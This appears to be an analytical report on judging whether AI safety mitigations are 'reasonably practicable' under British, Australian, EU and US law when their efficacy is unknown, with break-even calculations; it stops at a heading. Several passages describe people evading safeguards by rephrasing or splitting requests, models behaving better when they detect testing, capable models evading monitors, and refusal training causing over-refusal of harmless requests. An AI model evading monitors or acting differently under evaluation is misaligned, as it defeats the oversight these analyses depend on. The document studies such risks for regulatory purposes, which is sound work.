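# Judging what is reasonably practicable when the efficacy of AI safety mitigations is unknown

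## What "reasonably practicable" asks, and where efficacy comes in

British safety law uses the standard "reasonably practicable" to decide how far a person or company, called the dutyholder, must go to reduce a risk. An employer who must keep people safe "so far as is reasonably practicable" has to take every precaution except those whose cost is out of proportion to the risk they remove. Australia and New Zealand have similar wording in their safety laws.

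Applying the standard means comparing what a precaution costs with what it achieves. This is hard for developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models because nobody knows what many of their safety measures achieve. Developers can say what a measure costs and how a model scored on a test after they applied it, but there is no agreed estimate of how much harm the measure prevents in the world.

### A roadway in a coal mine

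The usual reading of "reasonably practicable" comes from a case about the death of Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery in South Wales. He was walking along a "travelling road", a passage that miners used to reach their work, when a large part of its side fell and killed him. The road was about 400 yards long, and timber supported roughly half of it, but not the stretch where Edwards died. The rock there contained a "glassy slant", a hard, slippery surface that does not bind to the material around it, and inspection would not have found it.

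The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who breached this duty was liable unless it could prove that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Board argued that the accident had happened on a stretch of road that nothing had marked as dangerous, so a duty to support that stretch would amount to a duty to support every road in every mine. The trial judge agreed, but the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the decision.

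Lawyers and regulators still quote Lord Justice Asquith's account of the test. He held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and has a defence only if he proves that the two are in "gross disproportion" and that the risk is insignificant beside the sacrifice. Asquith added that the owner must weigh them before the accident.

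The Board had not made one. Its officials had never considered whether they could reasonably support this road, although more than half of the existing roads already had supports, according to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a summary by a legal-advice body for social care. The three judges disagreed about whether to weigh the cost of timbering this one road or all of them. Asquith thought the Board's evidence was insufficient either way. The Board therefore lost because it had the burden of proof, and the court never worked out whether the timber would have been worth the money.

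### SFAIRP, ALARP and gross disproportion

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the main British statute on workplace safety, uses the words "so far as is reasonably practicable", or SFAIRP. Engineers and risk specialists prefer "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which describes the level of risk that remains once a dutyholder has done what the law requires. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats the two as essentially the same in its staff guide, *ALARP "at a glance"*. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), which covers the nuclear industry, also calls them interchangeable for practical purposes. It points out that neither means eliminating risk at any cost, so people can still get hurt when a risk is ALARP.

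In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company adopts a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs. Under ALARP, as HSE explains, the dutyholder must adopt the measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A precaution that costs somewhat more than it saves is therefore still compulsory. How far costs can exceed benefits before the dutyholder may reject a measure depends partly on the size of the risk, and the limit is higher for larger risks. Regulators sometimes express this limit as a number, the disproportion factor, though the law does not set one.

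The October 2025 issue of *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has inspectors ask what more the dutyholder could do to reduce the risk, and why the dutyholder should not do it. Lack of funds is not an acceptable answer to the second question, because ONR holds every dutyholder to the same standard whatever its resources. In most workplaces, nobody has to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it, because accepted good practice already settles what to do. This weighing matters most for new technologies, where there may be no accepted good practice.

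Some lawyers dispute whether "gross" belongs in the test. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, quotes a 2011 Supreme Court opinion that described gross disproportion as "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". Nail welcomes a government taskforce's proposal to ask simply what is proportionate; Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had suggested much the same test to the taskforce. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government conceded that the law does not define "grossly disproportionate" and promised a statutory definition for the nuclear industry, which it aims to settle by the end of 2026. The outcome will affect how much weight the test gives to safety, but either version requires somebody to estimate what the precaution would achieve.

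Regulators also sort risks by size into three regions, a scheme HSE first devised for nuclear power stations. A risk is unacceptable if even people in the most dangerous trades, such as mining and offshore fishing, would not put up with it. A broadly acceptable risk is the kind most people run every day when they cross the road or take a train. Tolerable risks lie in between, and society lives with them for the sake of some benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, describes risks in this middle region as tolerable only when they are ALARP.

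The legal duty applies in all three regions, not only the middle one, as ONR makes clear. A risk may remain unacceptable after the dutyholder has done everything reasonably practicable, and a dutyholder may breach the law by leaving out a cheap precaution even when the risk is broadly acceptable. The regions mainly help a regulator decide where to direct its attention. HSE has been reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles behind the regions. Efficacy matters here too, because nobody can place a risk in a region without some idea of how much the existing precautions have reduced it.

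### The parts of the comparison

HSE defines a risk as the likelihood that a hazard will cause harm, together with a measure of the harm. Those are two of the quantities in the comparison, and the cost of the precaution is another. The fourth is easy to miss. When HSE explains how to express the two sides in money, it counts risk as a benefit only "in so far as it is being reduced". Efficacy is the size of that reduction: the fraction of the real risk that the precaution removes in use. In symbols, with *p* for the likelihood of the harm, *L* for its severity in money and *e* for efficacy:

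benefit of the precaution = *p* × *L* × *e*

Suppose an accident has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year and would do £10 million of damage. The expected loss is £100,000 a year. A precaution that costs £50,000 a year and removes 90% of the risk is worth £90,000 a year, so the dutyholder clearly must take it. If the same precaution removes only 1% of the risk, it is worth £1,000 a year and costs fifty times that. The legal answer reverses because of efficacy alone, since the likelihood, severity and cost are the same in both cases.

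In HSE's examples, spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, and spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. Both examples assume that the spending prevents the harm. If the £1 million bought a device that might not stop the explosion, it would no longer be obvious that the spending was proportionate.

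A safety measure can have negative efficacy if it adds more risk than it removes. ONR expects dutyholders to consider whether a measure brings new risks, for instance by activating when it should not.

In *Edwards* the parties largely took efficacy for granted. The trial judge accepted that timbering would have made the road more secure, and the argument was about expense and how many roads the Board would have to treat. Miners had long experience of props, and half of the road already had them. Nobody could know where the next glassy slant lay, so the uncertainty was about likelihood.

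AI developers are also uncertain about likelihood and severity, and in addition they do not know how well their precautions work. The Board's officials had never considered the question, whereas a developer may have studied a mitigation for years and still have no defensible figure for *e*. The Court of Appeal did not have to say what follows in that situation.

### Four mitigations and their costs

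Most of the AI models at issue are large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text from enormous amounts of it and can then hold conversations, write software and operate computers for a user. Developers try to prevent harms such as a model giving detailed help with building a weapon, or doing damage by itself while carrying out a task. A mitigation is any measure meant to reduce the risk of such harms, and four kinds recur in the debate.

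Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how a rater would score any answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the original model. Developers pay for the raters and for computing during training, but the method adds no delay when somebody uses the model. The model may get worse at some tasks that the raters did not consider. It may also learn to give answers that raters like but that are false or unsafe.

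Refusal training has the narrower aim of making the model decline harmful requests. Developers pair examples of such requests with refusals, and often add similar-looking harmless requests with helpful answers so that the model learns to tell the two apart. They may use RLHF for this or train on the examples directly. The main drawback is that the model may also refuse harmless requests, such as a nurse asking what dose of a drug is dangerous or an engineer asking how a piece of malicious software works. Refusal training generally leaves the underlying knowledge in the model and changes only when the model will produce it.

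A classifier is a separate model, often a smaller one, that screens what users send or what the main model produces. It scores each text for harmfulness, and the system blocks anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text, so the developer has to choose a balance. Running a classifier on every message takes computing power and can delay the reply, but developers can update it without retraining the main model. Classifiers protect only where the developer controls the whole system, because somebody who downloads a model and runs it privately can leave the classifier out.

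Monitoring means watching a model's outputs, written reasoning or actions while it is in use, to detect harm and respond. Another model usually reviews these first and passes suspicious cases to people, who may stop the task, close the account or investigate further. Detection reduces risk only if a response follows in time, so the efficacy of monitoring depends as much on the staff and procedures behind it as on the detector. Monitoring uses computing power and reviewers' time, reduces users' privacy, and causes delay if risky actions must wait for approval. A developer may also give up some capability by avoiding designs whose reasoning people cannot read.

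### Why a test score is not efficacy

Developers typically test a safeguard by running a fixed list of harmful requests and reporting the share that the model refused or the filter blocked. If that share is 98%, there are several reasons not to use 0.98 as *e* in the formula.

Test requests tend to be short and blunt, whereas real ones may arrive midway through a long conversation, in another language, or inside a file the model opened for some other purpose. The test also counts every request equally. Efficacy is the share of the risk that a safeguard removes, and most of the risk may come from a few requests by capable people. A safeguard that stops 98 idle questions but misses the two that would have led to a disaster has a high score and an efficacy near zero. Blocking a request also removes little risk if the person can get the same help elsewhere.

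Unlike rock pressing on mine timbers, people look for ways around a safeguard. A person who wants a harmful answer can rephrase the request, split it into innocent-looking parts, or copy a method that worked for somebody else. If each attempt has a 2% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, and the success rate for single attempts is not enough to determine whether the true figure is higher or lower. It could be higher because attackers learn, or lower because a filter that blocks one version of a request may also block its variants.

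Models may also detect that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and may then behave better than they would in use. Mining engineers never had to allow for this, because colliery timber carries the same load whether or not an inspector is present. When a model does behave differently under test, adding more test cases of the same kind does not help, because the model may detect those too.

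These problems mostly make a safeguard look better than it is, but a test can also make it look worse. Testers sometimes choose the hardest requests they can devise, or switch off the monitoring that would catch a persistent attacker in practice. A test score is therefore neither an estimate of efficacy nor a reliable upper or lower limit on it.

Several sources bear on whether the reasonably practicable test can still give answers when *e* is unknown. Calculation can show how low efficacy would have to be before a mitigation stopped being worth its cost. Courts have ruled on precautions of doubtful effect, regulators have issued guidance on uncertain controls, and engineers have faced a similar difficulty with software in nuclear plants and with systems that stop trains. The evidence on AI itself includes experiments on safety training, tests of filters and monitoring, the record of systems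 already in use, and the judgement of experts and outside reviewers. Some of this evidence may narrow the range of *e*, and the rest bears on what a dutyholder must do while the range stays wide.

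## Which AI laws and codes call for a judgement of proportion

Whether not knowing a mitigation's efficacy causes legal trouble depends on which law applies. As of December 2026, the reasonably practicable test applies to AI mainly through work safety law in Britain and Australia, where it binds businesses that use AI more clearly than those that build it. The European Union (EU) instead requires companies to reduce risk to an acceptable level. The American states that have legislated on the most advanced models require developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, but largely leave the courts to decide what level of safety is enough.

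### Work safety law in Britain and Australia

Britain's HSE considers that the 1974 Act already covers AI at work, because the Act sets objectives and lets the dutyholder choose how to meet them, whatever the technology. An employer whose use of AI affects health and safety must assess the risk and introduce controls "to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable", including controls against cyber attack. HSE's plans for 2026/27 include new guidance on how safety regulation applies to AI.

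HSE claims authority over AI in the workplaces it inspects and in the design, manufacture and supply of machinery and equipment for work. This clearly covers a chemical plant that lets a model adjust its valves. It less clearly covers a company that trains a general-purpose model and sells access over the internet. Section 3 of the 1974 Act requires employers to protect people outside their workforce from the risks of the business, so far as is reasonably practicable, and a lawyer could argue that this duty applies to releasing a dangerous model. HSE does not address this argument in its statement.

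The company that must apply the test may therefore know less about a model's safeguards than the company that made them. The plant operator buys a model with refusal training already in it and has no way to inspect that training. But the operator can choose controls that it understands better, such as stopping the model from opening certain valves, requiring a person to approve each change, or keeping a conventional cut-out whose failure rate engineers have measured. It may be able to make a sound comparison for these controls even if nobody can make one for the refusal training.

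HSE hopes that benchmarks will develop until AI risk "is no longer novel" and companies manage it like any other risk. HSE is contributing to international standards. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, has supported research into AI at major hazard sites.

Australian law is more explicit than British law about what a dutyholder must weigh. Section 18 of the model Work Health and Safety law, which every state and territory except Victoria has adopted with some variations, defines "reasonably practicable" by a list. A business must consider how likely the risk is, how much harm could result, what it knows or ought reasonably to know about the risk and the ways of reducing it, and "the availability and suitability" of those ways. After assessing these, it must consider the cost, including whether it is "grossly disproportionate to the risk".

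The word "suitability" brings efficacy into this list. A measure that hardly works is not a suitable way to reduce a risk, so a business could reject it on that ground. Without that word, section 18 could give odd results, because it compares a measure's cost with the whole risk, not with the part the measure would remove. A measure costing A$1 million might then look proportionate to a A$10 million risk even if it removed only a thousandth of that risk.

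The section also covers what a business "ought reasonably to know", so a company that has never tested a mitigation cannot plead ignorance if a reasonable inquiry would have given it an answer. It is less helpful when a company has made every reasonable inquiry and still has no answer.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including software that sorts job applications, scores people's credit or helps to run a power grid. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The European Commission's *Article 9*, consolidated to July 2026, requires the provider to take measures so that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. The provider must also eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through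 design and development.

Neither phrase mentions cost. Other parts of Article 9 are less strict. It covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate through design or by giving users adequate information, and it calls for "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the Act's various requirements. It does not specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable. The provider has to decide first, and a national authority may later disagree.

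Providers must test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so they cannot choose the pass mark after seeing the results. For software that sorts job applications, the test may come close to measuring the harm itself, for example by measuring how often the software wrongly rejects qualified women. Such a test is much less informative about a safeguard that determined people will try to defeat, for the same reasons that a test score differs from efficacy.

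Nobody has to comply with Article 9 yet. The main high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation.

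Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law, so the standards could come to serve the same purpose as relevant good practice in British workplaces. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the July changes "more cosmetic than real". The changes left the wording on acceptable risk as it was.

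### Would ALARP be a better rule?

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argued that this rule was unworkable and that ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") would be better. The paper drew on the history of medical devices, where EU law already used the phrase "as far as possible". In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated the phrase as similar to ALARP, and the standards body then clarified that European manufacturers could not take economic considerations into account.

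The organisations that certify devices reported that they were now unsure when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep weighing costs, but in a separate document. Certifiers came to accept "state of the art" measures as evidence that a manufacturer had done everything possible, although the phrase seems to mean little more than current good practice in the industry.

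Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a rule that makes the trade-off explicit. In their example, a speed limit of 5 km/h would prevent many accidents but make driving almost useless, so every society accepts some risk on the roads. Under a test of reasonableness, a company has to explain what a precaution costs, how it affects the system's usefulness, and why the company went no further. ALARP's gross disproportion test adds a bias towards safety, which they think suits AI because some of its risks are improbable but very grave.

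The medical device history is good evidence that companies will invent a stopping point when the law does not set one. But the evidence comes from a few documents, and it does not show that devices became less safe under the stricter rule.

The argument is weaker when efficacy is unknown. A provider can follow "as far as possible" knowing only that a measure reduces risk, but to follow ALARP it also needs to know roughly by how much. Fraser and Bello y Villarino list four factors that common law courts weigh in negligence cases: the likelihood of harm, its severity, the cost of precautions and their effect on the usefulness of the activity. They don't list how well the precaution works as a separate factor, although they do ask whether a measure's cost is worth the reduction in risk. They point out that courts rarely calculate this precisely and aim only to avoid obvious disproportion. That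 is reasonable when people have a rough idea of the reduction, but if efficacy could be anything from 1% to 90%, a company may be unable to say whether the cost is obviously disproportionate.

They resolve uncertainty in favour of precaution. When a company is deciding whether to add a mitigation, this presumably means assuming that the mitigation works. A company that did this for every doubtful mitigation would again be following something close to an "as far as possible" standard. But when the company is deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, the cautious assumption is that the mitigation does not work. A legal rule to "err on the side of caution" therefore has to specify which decision it covers, or no one will know what to assume about efficacy.

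Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge that commercial providers have an interest in resolving uncertainties in the way that costs them least. Under ALARP, a manufacturer that used to hide its cost-benefit analysis could publish one with a convenient figure for efficacy. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want regulators and affected groups to have a say in what counts as acceptable. That would help with disputes about values, but somebody would still have to check the efficacy figure.

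Legislators adopted part of what Fraser and Bello y Villarino recommended. The European Parliament had proposed both "as far as technically feasible" and a requirement that risks be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The final Act includes the first phrase but omits "reasonably" from the second. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had thought that "technically feasible" would be practicable only if other references to reasonableness softened it.

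Scholars disagree about whether the EU AI Act calls for a judgement of proportion. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, holds that the high-risk rules already amount to ALARP, so providers must reduce risk until doing more would be grossly disproportionate. Article 9 does not use those words, and the source Teichmann cites for the claim is a paper about investment risk. Ebers, in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, reads the Act as leaving no room to weigh a system's risks against its usefulness. The courts will have to settle this once the rules apply.

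### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act covers the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must "assess and mitigate" the systemic risks their models may create, but Article 55 sets no required level of mitigation and mentions neither cost nor acceptability. The delay to the high-risk rules does not affect these duties, which have applied since August 2025 and have been enforced since August 2026.

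The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the detail. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake produced its Safety and Security chapter. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs say that the Code is voluntary and that they expected these duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. A signatory can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Parliament notes that only a harmonised standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, and the Commission had not requested one for these models by October 2026.

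Signatories must decide in advance what would make a risk acceptable. They normally do this by defining tiers of model capability, at least one of which the model has not yet reached, and describing the mitigations each tier would require. They may release a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that companies choose the acceptable level themselves, but that setting it in advance prevents them from adjusting it when they want to release a model.

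The Code requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty about how effective mitigations are, including the chance that somebody circumvents or disables them. Mitigations must also be "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for instance when users try to trick the model into ignoring its training.

Efficacy matters differently here than under the British test. Suppose that a model without safeguards has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster, and that its developer has set the acceptable level at 1 in 10,000. The safeguards must then remove at least 90% of the risk. If the evidence supports only a range from 50% to 95%, the remaining risk is between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000. The developer cannot show that it has met its own limit, and if it applies a proper safety margin, it should not release the model. Under the reasonably practicable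 test, the developer would be deciding whether to install the safeguards. If they are cheap enough to be worth installing at 50% efficacy, the uncertainty does not change that decision.

The Code comes close to requiring an efficacy estimate. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must compare the risks when mitigations are in place with the risks when the model is "fully elicited", meaning that testers have drawn out as much of its ability as they can. It must also describe each safety mitigation and its limitations. Signatories must usually give some independent evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, which lets outsiders make a similar comparison.

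A signatory may express risk as a score such as "moderate" or "critical", without giving numbers. It could therefore report that mitigations reduce a risk from critical to moderate without indicating whether they remove half of the risk or nearly all of it.

Proportionality appears in the Code's recitals, its introductory statements of principle. Signatories recognise that assessment and mitigation should be "proportionate to the risks", and the recital applies this mainly to the depth of scrutiny and the detail of documents. Another recital gives weight to precaution where scientific data do not allow a complete assessment. Under the provisions on acceptance, a company cannot justify releasing a model with an unacceptable risk on the grounds that further mitigation would be too expensive. British law would require the company to keep adding cheap mitigations even once the risk is acceptable.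 The Code's acceptance provisions do not, although the Code does expect companies to keep up with the state of the art in many cases.

### How much testing is proportionate

Learning how well a mitigation works also costs money, and a company or regulator has to decide when to stop. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) considers how much model testing the EU may require. Several of the authors work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. EU law requires regulators to act proportionately, which means their measures must be suitable, necessary and balanced.

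On their account, an evaluation is suitable if it provides a minimum amount of information about the risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect changes in a model's performance, relate closely to the risk and use sound measurement methods. An evaluation is necessary if no other provides at least as much information with less trouble and expense. It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh the information it provides.

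They illustrate this with the risk that somebody uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. A cheap test called HonestCyberEval shows the model which pieces of code contain the flaws. A model that fails even with that help is unlikely to succeed in the real world, but a pass is only weak evidence that it would succeed. BountyBench is more realistic and takes more work to set up, and CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to cost the most. A regulator could require the cheap test first and ask for the others only if the results suggested a higher risk.

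The same approach could save money when testing safeguards, though the results would be interpreted the other way round. A simple attack that defeats a safeguard shows that it is weak without an expensive test, so only safeguards that pass need harder tests before anyone relies on them.

Mougan and colleagues suggest that testing should continue until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. They give this considerable weight because EU law also requires precaution. They do not define "enough", and they call the weighing of information against burden "an open challenge". They would also take account of a company's size and capacity, which British nuclear inspectors do not, so their approach might require less testing from a small developer than the inspectors' approach would.

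### American duties to publish and report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer applies mitigations, how it reviews whether they are adequate before deploying a model, and how it uses outsiders to assess how well the mitigations work. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers.

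New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the payments news site The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits begin in 2028.

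None of these laws requires a developer to make its models reasonably safe. A developer that published a framework with modest aims, followed it and reported every incident on time would comply. California's SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version left out this ban.

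A duty of reasonable care would have raised the problem of efficacy directly, because a court would have had to decide whether the developer's safeguards were good enough. A duty to publish only requires the developer to describe what it does without misleading people. Publication can still produce evidence about efficacy if the frameworks are specific, and auditors in Illinois may produce more if they examine how well mitigations work as well as whether developers applied them.

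Negligence law still governs the question of reasonable safety. Once a model has harmed someone, that person can sue the developer for failing to take reasonable care, and a judge or jury then weighs factors much like the four that Fraser and Bello y Villarino list. The person suing normally has the burden of proof, whereas in *Edwards* it lay on the Coal Board. A published framework may help the claimant by showing what the developer knew about a mitigation's weaknesses and what it had promised to do about them.

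### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Wording or duty | Who judges | Must efficacy be shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 (Britain) | "So far as is reasonably practicable" | The dutyholder, then HSE and the courts | Not expressly, but the comparison needs an estimate |
| Model Work Health and Safety law, section 18 (Australia) | "Availability and suitability" of ways to reduce the risk; cost "grossly disproportionate to the risk" | The business, then regulators and the courts | In effect, as part of suitability |
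| AI Act, Article 9 (EU, from December 2027) | Risk "judged to be acceptable"; reduced "in as far as technically feasible" | The provider, then national authorities | Through tests against thresholds set in advance |
| AI Act, Article 55 (EU) | "Assess and mitigate" systemic risks | The provider, then the AI Office | The article sets no required level |
| Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter (EU, voluntary) | "Appropriate" mitigations; acceptable risk with a safety margin | The provider, which reports to the AI Office | Yes, by comparing risk with mitigations and with the model fully elicited, though not necessarily in numbers |
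| SB 53 (California) | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | The developer; the attorney general enforces | No, but the framework must describe how outsiders assess it |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | The developer; the state enforces | No required level |
| SB 315 (Illinois, from January 2027) | Similar duties, with annual audits from 2028 | The developer and an independent auditor | No required level; audits may provide evidence |
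| Negligence law (United States) | Reasonable care | A judge or jury, after harm | The claimant normally has to show that better care would have prevented the harm |

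## The calculation when efficacy is unknown

A developer can sometimes tell whether a mitigation is reasonably practicable without knowing its exact efficacy. The developer can work out the lowest efficacy at which the mitigation would still be worth its cost, then consider whether the true efficacy could plausibly be lower.

### The formula and the break-even point

A dutyholder must adopt a mitigation unless

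*C* > *D* × *p* × *L* × *e*

*C* is the yearly cost of the mitigation, *D* the disproportion factor, *p* the yearly chance of the harm, *L* the loss if it happens, and *e* the efficacy. The right-hand side is the benefit of the mitigation multiplied by *D*. HSE describes the same comparison in words. It offers no formula for deciding when disproportion becomes gross, but its rules of thumb for *D* range from 2 to 10.

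Break-even efficacy, written *e**, is the value of *e* at which the two sides are equal:

*e** = *C* / (*D* × *p* × *L*)

The dutyholder must adopt the mitigation if its true efficacy is at or above *e**, and may leave it out otherwise.

*C* is a yearly average. HSE adds up all the costs over a period such as ten years, gives less weight to the later ones, and divides by the number of years. This makes refusal training, which a developer pays for mostly at the start, comparable with a classifier, which costs money with every message. Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, dutyholders also subtract any savings the measure brings them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes RLHF as commercially valuable because it also makes models more helpful. If RLHF pays for itself, *C* is zero or less, and the developer must use it if it removes any risk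 at all. The developer can then apply the test without knowing how much risk RLHF removes.

Governments use the same method when they cannot measure a benefit. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British guide to judging public spending, calls the break-even point a "switching value" and says officials should calculate switching values for their preferred option. In an example from HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a project's initial investment could rise from £2 million to £2.58 million before the project stopped being worthwhile, so officials need only decide whether an overrun of that size is likely.

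American regulators call this break-even analysis. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends it when an agency cannot quantify a rule's benefits. One of his examples is a rule requiring rear-view cameras in cars. On most reasonable assumptions, the rule's costs exceeded its measurable benefits by at least $200 million, so it was worth making only if the unmeasured benefits, such as sparing parents the anguish of running over their own child, were worth at least that much. Sunstein finds the method most helpful when an agency can set an upper or lower bound on the unknown quantity. Without bounds or a useful comparison, the agency can offer only what he calls a "conditional justification", which is that the rule is worth its cost if the benefit reaches a certain size.

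### A worked example

Suppose a developer is considering a monitoring system that would cost £2 million a year. Without it, the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that would do £5 billion of damage, so the expected loss is £5 million a year. Then *e** is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4, if *D* is 1, and 0.04 if *D* is 10.

The developer has poor evidence about how well the monitoring works and can say only that it would remove between 5% and 90% of the risk. At *D* = 10, the developer must install the system, because even a 5% reduction saves £250,000 a year, and ten times that is £2.5 million, which is more than the cost. At *D* = 1, the benefit could be anything from £250,000 to £4.5 million, so the developer can't tell whether it must install the system. At any *D* of 8 or more, even the lowest estimate would be enough to require installation.

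If the chance of disaster is only 1 in 10,000, the expected loss falls to £500,000 a year and *e** at *D* = 1 rises to 4. No mitigation can remove four times the risk that exists, so the developer may leave this one out without knowing its efficacy. Slides from a meeting of UKOPA (2006), the British pipeline operators' association, recommend a similar shortcut. They call it "simplest" to assume that a measure eliminates the risk, which means setting *e* to 1. A measure that fails the test at *e* = 1 would also fail at any lower efficacy.

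The table gives *e** for the monitoring system at several values of *p* and *D*, and the outcome if efficacy is between 0.05 and 0.9.

| Yearly chance of disaster | *D* = 1 | *D* = 3 | *D* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.04: install | 0.013: install | 0.004: install |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4: open | 0.13: open | 0.04: install |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4: may leave out | 1.3: may leave out | 0.4: open |
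| 1 in 100,000 | 40: may leave out | 13: may leave out | 4: may leave out |

The calculation is inconclusive only when *e** falls inside the plausible range of *e*. Even then, the burden of proof may decide the case. In *Edwards* the mine owner had to prove gross disproportion, and a developer with the same burden would lose if its evidence were inconclusive.

Taking the midpoint of the range treats every value in it as equally likely, and the developer has no evidence for that. HM Treasury warns that estimating such probabilities is "often challenging and subjective". The midpoint of 0.05 and 0.9 is 0.475, which is just above 0.4, so using it would require the developer to install the system even at *D* = 1.

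The ends of the range need evidence too. At *D* = 10 the developer must install the system because its efficacy is at least 0.05 and *e** is 0.04. If the lowest plausible efficacy were 0.03, the calculation would no longer settle whether the developer must install it. In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) doubts that officials who cannot estimate a quantity can reliably say how high or low it might be. He expects them to make the range too narrow, especially at the disastrous end, because groups tend to suppress dissent and because years without an accident make a rare event seem impossible.

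HM Treasury partly corrects for optimism by having departments compare their past forecasts with what happened and reduce new estimates of benefits by the average error. AI developers cannot yet do the same for estimates of efficacy, because they do not know how much harm their earlier mitigations prevented.

### When the likelihood is just as uncertain

So far we have assumed that *p* is known. Suppose instead that the yearly chance of disaster could be anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, a twentyfold range about as wide as the range for efficacy. At *D* = 10, *e** then lies between 0.02 and 0.4. This overlaps with the range of *e*, so the developer no longer has a clear duty to install the system.

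The two uncertainties multiply, so the benefit before applying *D* could be anywhere from £25,000 to £9 million a year, a 360-fold range. A larger *D* can raise the whole range above the cost without narrowing it, but here that would take a *D* of 80, far higher than any regulator's rule of thumb.

However, *p* and *e* enter the formula only as a product, which is the amount by which the mitigation lowers the yearly chance of disaster. In the example, the system is worth its cost at *D* = 10 if it lowers that chance by at least 1 in 25,000. Direct evidence about this reduction would be enough, even if nobody knew the initial risk.

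Multiplying the average chance of disaster by the monitor's average efficacy can also give the wrong answer, because efficacy may be lowest where the danger is greatest. A very capable model might be both more likely to cause a disaster and better at evading its monitor. Suppose there are two equally likely situations. In one, the chance of disaster is 1 in 500 and the monitor removes 5% of the risk. In the other, the chance is 1 in 10,000 and the monitor removes 90%. Multiplying the averages gives a benefit of about £2.5 million a year, enough to justify the system at *D* = 1. Calculating the benefit in each situation and then averaging gives only £475,000. A developer that tests its monitor on weak models and estimates the danger from strong ones could make this mistake without noticing.

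### Several mitigations at once

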